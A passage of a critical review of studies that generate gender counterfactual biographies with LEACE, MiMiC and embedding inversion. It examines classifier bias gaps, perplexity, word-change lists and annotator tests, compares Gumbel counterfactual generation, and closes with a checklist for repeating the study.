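| Originals plus MiMiC texts | 86.12 | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ texts | 85.76 | 80.31 | 10.59 |

Adding LEACE, MiMiC or MiMiC+ texts narrowed the gap. Avitan and colleagues write that the added texts narrowed it more than deleting pronouns and similar markers did, but this is true only of MiMiC+, and only by 0.63 points. Deletion, which needs no encoder or inverter, worked better than adding LEACE or MiMiC texts. Avitan and colleagues also write that the added texts improved the prediction of professions. F1 rose in all three cases, but accuracy rose only with LEACE.

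Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with gender, because adding a counterfactual for every biography doubles the training data. The study has no test that adds unedited reconstructions instead. It also has no test of the obvious simpler alternative, which is to add copies of the originals with the pronouns swapped by a program.

Another concern is that the classifier may have been tested partly on its own training data. Its training set contained 7,578 biographies of men and 6,982 of women, exactly the numbers that the word analysis took from the development set, which was reserved for evaluation. The evaluation then used all 39,369 biographies in the development set. If these are the same texts, more than a third of the biographies used to test the classifier were also used to train it.

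Still, the edit with the most stereotyped output narrowed the gap most. Suppose MiMiC+ turns a male physician's biography into one that reads like a nurse's, but the label remains "physician". The classifier then learns that vocabulary typical of women's biographies is compatible with being a physician, which plausibly explains the narrower gap. It also learns from the same text that some registered nurses are physicians, which is false and may explain why accuracy fell slightly.

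### The gap that remains without gender markers

Removing the overt markers reduced the gap by only about a fifth, from 14.27 to 11.22. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that if men's and women's biographies within a profession differed only in those markers, removing them would make the two groups of texts statistically alike, and any classifier would recognise men and women at the same rate. A real gap that remains therefore implies that the texts differ in other ways and that the classifier uses those differences.

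But some of the 11.22 points may be due to chance. The development set probably contains about 140 rappers. If 15 of them were women and the classifier recognised 70 percent of rappers of either gender, chance would typically shift the women's rate by about 12 points. Such errors don't cancel out, because the gaps are squared before they are averaged. In a test on a smaller version of the dataset, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a root-mean-square gap of 28.50 for the newer model Llama 3.1, but an overall gap between the genders of only 6.05. Small groups may explain part of the difference between the two figures.

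The markers may also have remained in the test biographies, since Avitan and colleagues describe a single evaluation set and do not mention deleting the markers from it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a neural network trained without the word "she" gave the word even more attention when it appeared in a test biography. The earlier version of the Avitan paper gives the gap without markers as 1.19, while every other gap in the same table is above 10. That version describes the measure as a mean instead of a root mean square, which might explain the low figure, but a misprint for 11.19 seems at least as likely.

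De-Arteaga and colleagues provide separate evidence that the remaining differences are real. They still found large gaps in some occupations after deleting the markers. With first names removed, swapping the markers for those of the other gender changed the predicted occupation for only 4.6 to 12.2 percent of biographies, depending on the classifier. The researchers suggest that men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different things or present themselves differently. For example, a classifier might identify fewer female surgeons because of the kind of surgery they describe. Fixing that would require changing the biography's description of the work, not just its pronouns.

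## Checking whether the edit caused the changes

When a physician's biography comes back as a registered nurse's, the edit is the most obvious of several possible explanations. The inverter makes mistakes even without an edit. An edited vector may also be unlike anything in the inverter's training data, in which case its output may be unreliable. Some differences arise by chance, because a very small shift in the vector can change a date or town.

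Comparing the counterfactual texts with reconstructions accounts for the inverter's usual mistakes, at least on average. It doesn't account for mistakes the inverter makes only with edited vectors, because every reconstruction starts from an unedited one. One reconstruction per biography also doesn't show how much some other small change to the vector would have altered the text.

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the edit's effects from the inverter's. They note that the inverter often changes numbers and places or rephrases the text, and they treat improving it as a separate problem. One of their LEACE examples contains a change of place that could be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The reconstruction places a physician assistant's first degree at "Metropolitan State College in DeKalb, MN", while the edited text places it at the same college in Denver,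 Colorado. DeKalb is in Illinois, and there was a Metropolitan State College in Denver, so the mistake is probably in the reconstruction.

Another example suggests that the inverter handles edited vectors less well than unedited ones. A reconstruction describes a woman listed on FreeOnes, a website that profiles models. After MiMiC, the text describes a man ranked third in the "FreeOne International Collection". The same change in spelling appears in the word lists of May 2024, where three forms of "freeones" are among the words that fell most when women's biographies became men's, and three forms of "freeone" are among those that rose most. The inverter could spell the name correctly from an unedited vector. Perhaps its training data included few profiles of men from this site, so the edited vectors were unlike any it was trained on.

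A simple test is to run each counterfactual text through the encoder and measure how far the resulting vector is from the edited one. If the distance is much larger than for reconstructions, the inverter has failed to put the edited vector into words. Avitan and colleagues do not report this distance.

Still, Saillenfest's test on short biographies suggests that the inverter did not cause all of the changes, since it could reproduce a text with swapped pronouns when given the right vector.

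### Fluency and fidelity

Avitan and colleagues checked the quality of the texts partly with perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) ]

N is the number of tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/18, the perplexity would be 18, as if it had been choosing among 18 equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean more predictable text. The 2025 version gives averages under two models, Mistral 7B and the older GPT-2:

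| Texts | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Reconstructions | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| LEACE texts | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| MiMiC texts | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| MiMiC+ texts | 19.14 | 48.84 |

The edited texts are about as predictable as the reconstructions, which supports the paper's claim that the edits do little harm to fluency. But the reconstructions have lower perplexity than the originals, even though they are imperfect copies. Avitan and colleagues suggest that the inverter simplifies the text. Replacing an unusual name or employer with a common one would lower perplexity and make the biography less accurate. The ranking of the three edits also depends on the model used to measure perplexity, with MiMiC+ highest under Mistral and lowest under GPT-2.

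In the May 2024 version, the perplexity of the reconstructions under Mistral 7B was 46.71, more than twice the later figure. The inverter's training changed between the versions, and the sample of biographies may have changed too. Either could explain the drop, but the drop doesn't show whether the later inverter preserved facts better. Perplexity measures fluency, and a fluent reconstruction can still get facts wrong, as in Dr. Ahn's certificate from the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics".

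### Word lists from three versions

The lists of changed words also differ between versions, partly because the measure changed. In the first version, Avitan and colleagues used this score:

Δ(w) = [p(w | original) − p(w | edited)] / [p(w | original) − p(w | reconstructed) + 1]

The denominator is meant to account for the inverter, but it is always close to 1, so it barely changes the score. Suppose "the" makes up 4 percent of the words in the originals and 5 percent in both the reconstructions and the edited texts. The inverter caused the whole rise, and the score is −0.01 / 0.99, or about −0.0101. If "the" had stayed at 4 percent in the reconstructions, the edit would have caused the whole rise, and the score would be −0.01, almost the same. The log ratio in the 2025 version separates the two cases, giving 0 in the first and 0.22 in the second.

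The first version's lists contain signs of this problem. The words "a", "been", "featured" and "one" rose whether MiMiC was turning men's biographies into women's or the reverse, while "affiliated" fell in both directions. An inverter biased toward certain words would produce that pattern. Yet the paper counts "a" among the function words that become more common in men's biographies, and "featured" and "affiliated" among the professional terms on the masculine side.

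The changes in "of" and "the" are harder to dismiss. These words ranked third and fourth among those that became more common when women's biographies were changed to men's, and they became less common when men's were changed to women's. Avitan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that male authors use more articles and certain prepositions. But the prepositions "in" and "to" moved the other way.

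The later lists don't include "of" or "the", but that doesn't refute the finding. The first score is close to a plain difference in frequency, so it favours common words. The later lists use a log ratio, which favours rare words, so a word that rose from 4 to 5 percent would never reach the top 30. The sample also shrank from 77,711 biographies to 14,560, and the minimum frequency for a word fell from ten to five.

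We can be more confident in a word that survives such changes. "Developer" appears on the masculine side in both later versions, and "caring" fell in both when MiMiC turned women's biographies into men's. "Nurses" and "engineer" also recur, though in 2025 only in the MiMiC+ lists. But the versions draw on the same collection of biographies, so recurrence can reflect a quirk of the data. For example, "January" fell in both versions when women's biographies were turned into men's, perhaps because fashion models' profiles often give a date of birth.

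None of the versions tests whether the change in any single word is statistically significant. If a word occurs 20 times in total across two sets of equal size and the edit has no effect on it, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would still arise about 4 percent of the time. Among 5,000 such words, about 200 would split that unevenly by chance, and a chance split of 15 to 5 in favour of the edited texts gets the same score as a real tripling.

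### Did the edits make the texts worse?

The five annotators who judged gender for the 2025 version also compared original biographies with counterfactual texts. They chose which was more readable and which was more grammatical, or called the two comparable. Avitan and colleagues then tested whether annotators preferred the original in more than half of all 100 judgments. This test counts every tie as a vote against the original, so it would show no preference even if 50 judgments favoured the original, 50 were ties and none favoured the counterfactual.

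The last column below gives the result of the same test without the ties. In both columns, p is the probability that the original would get at least this many votes if its true share were one half.

| Edit | Biographies of | Original more readable | Edited more readable | Same | p, ties included | p, ties removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | women | 55 | 16 | 29 | 0.18 | < 0.001 |
| LEACE | men | 52 | 28 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.005 |
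| MiMiC | women | 71 | 21 | 8 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| MiMiC | men | 41 | 44 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MiMiC+ | women | 76 | 14 | 10 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| MiMiC+ | men | 41 | 46 | 13 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

For women's biographies edited with LEACE, the paper finds no significant preference. But annotators preferred the original in 55 of the 71 judgments that weren't ties, which would happen about twice in a million times if they were choosing at random. Excluding ties, the original is significantly more readable in four of the six comparisons instead of two.

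For grammar, the paper finds no significant preference in any comparison. With ties excluded, annotators again preferred the original in four comparisons, most clearly for women's biographies edited with MiMiC, by 37 to 6. These calculations assume that every judgment is independent, which is optimistic if several annotators judged the same pair. Agreement between annotators was also low, at 0.23 for readability and 0.21 for grammar, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

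This test cannot separate the effects of the edit from those of the inverter, since the original text went through neither. Still, annotators found men's biographies about as readable after MiMiC as before, so the inverter doesn't necessarily make a text harder to read. LEACE's poorer result on men's biographies may come from the mixed pronouns in its output.

The 2024 versions tested this better because both texts in each comparison had gone through the inverter. Three student volunteers compared each counterfactual text with its reconstruction. They preferred the reconstruction in 15 percent of pairs for LEACE, 18 percent for MiMiC and 30 percent for MiMiC+, and the counterfactual in only 7 to 9 percent. Most pairs were ties, and agreement was again low (0.20), but the results suggest that the edits themselves, especially MiMiC+, make the writing somewhat worse.

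Neither test measured whether the texts still described the same person. In the 2025 instructions, a lawyer who handles estates, trusts and wills becomes one who also handles "elder care" and "medical malpractice". The sample answer to both quality questions is "Same". That is reasonable for readability and grammar, but it means a text could add a legal speciality and still pass.

### A test without an inverter

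The tests in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* don't need an inverter, because the edited models write the text themselves. The method differs from the one used on the biographies, but Ravfogel and Cotterell worked on both.

The paper relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. In an intervention, a researcher changes a model and looks at what it writes. The new sentence may differ from an old one only because language models choose words partly at random. A counterfactual is what a particular existing sentence would have been if the edited model had written it with the same random draws.

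To answer such questions, the researchers separate the model's calculations from the randomness. At each position, the model gives every candidate word a score. The program adds a random number to each score, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the word with the highest total:

next word = the w with the largest score(w) + noise(w)

This method produces each word exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. Suppose "he" scores 2.0 and "she" scores 1.0, with noise of 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 1.4, so the model writes "he". If a gender edit swaps the scores and the noise stays the same, the totals become 1.1 and 2.4, and the model writes "she". Without an edit, the same noise always gives the same text, so this method doesn't introduce errors as the inverter does.

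An existing text has no record of the noise, so the algorithm randomly draws noise values that would have made the unedited model choose each observed word. It then runs the edited model with the same noise.

The method is limited because other ways of using random numbers give the same word probabilities but different counterfactuals. With Gumbel noise, a new word can replace the old one only if the edit raised the new word's probability relative to the old word's. This property is appealing, but some other kinds of noise share it, and no data on what the model writes can decide between them. The noise is also tied to positions in the text. If the edited model inserts one extra word, all the later noise is applied in a different context, so the rest of the text may change for reasons that have little to do with the edit.

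### Side effects on Wikipedia sentences

The researchers gave the models the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had them generate up to 25 more tokens. These sentences had little to do with the edits, so a precise edit should have left the continuations unchanged. The edits included MiMiC for gender, steering towards honesty, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. They also included MEMIT, a method for changing single facts, which the researchers used to make the models place the Louvre in Rome and koalas in New Zealand.

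An earlier version of the paper measures how much of the original the two versions of the text share before they first differ. It also reports a similarity score from an encoder, where the maximum is 1.

| Edit | Model | Shared opening | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Louvre | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.986 |
| MEMIT, koalas | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.976 |
| Gender steering (MiMiC) | GPT2-XL | about 30% | 0.863 |
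| Gender steering (MiMiC) | LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.867 |
| Honesty steering | LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.873 |
| Instruction tuning | LLaMA3-8b | about 24% | 0.870 |

The final version instead uses edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. It reports 10 to 15 percent for MEMIT and shows the results for gender steering only in a plot.

By the measures in the table, gender steering altered unrelated text about as much as instruction tuning did, although instruction tuning retrains the model. In one example, the steered text placed a species of moth in New Guinea instead of Sri Lanka, so place names can change without a faulty inverter. The shared opening is a harsh measure because it ignores everything after the first different word, but by the similarity scores, too, gender steering preserved text much less well than MEMIT did. According to the published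 abstract, common editing techniques have "considerable undesired side effects".

### What this adds about biographies

The researchers also had LLaMA3 continue 500 biographies of men from their opening words, then used MiMiC to steer the continuations towards women. Only 52.2 percent of the new continuations used exclusively female pronouns, while 23.2 percent kept male pronouns and 16.6 percent mixed the two. Some topics changed as well. An assistant professor who taught marketing, entrepreneurship and management now taught early childhood education and child development. Another continuation still described a professor of chemistry, but included the words "She received his B.S."

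The researchers had fitted this edit only to biographies of professors, so differences between occupations, such as surgeons and nurses, cannot explain the change of subject, though differences between academic fields can. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* suggests a second explanation, that once the model has written "she", its own associations may make childhood education a more likely continuation. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could put "she" into the text without editing the model and generate the rest with the same noise.

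Avitan's inverter creates a similar ambiguity, because it also writes text word by word and its training included biographies. The Gumbel experiments make it more plausible that a MiMiC edit can change someone's field of work. But they can't show whether the edit or the inverter turned a particular physician into a nurse, because they used different models from GTR-base, applied the edit again for every token, and kept the opening of each biography fixed, often including the job title.

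### A checklist for repeating the study

1. Use separate biographies to train the inverter, fit the edit and compare the texts. Publish the exact models and settings.
2. Produce four texts from each biography: a reconstruction, a counterfactual text, a reconstruction of the biography with its pronouns swapped, and a text from a vector with a dummy edit. For the dummy edit, assign gender labels at random, take the difference between the two groups' average vectors, and stretch it to the length of the real gender shift.
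3. Encode every output again and report its distance from the vector that the inverter was given.
4. Repeat the inversion with a second inverter that has never seen a biography. Changes that appear with only one inverter are weak evidence about the edit.
5. Publish the counts for every word in both directions. Test each change by randomly swapping the edited and unedited text within each pair many times, and correct for the number of words tested.
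6. Ask annotators whether the job, credentials, places and dates still match the original. Compare edited texts with reconstructions, and report ties separately.
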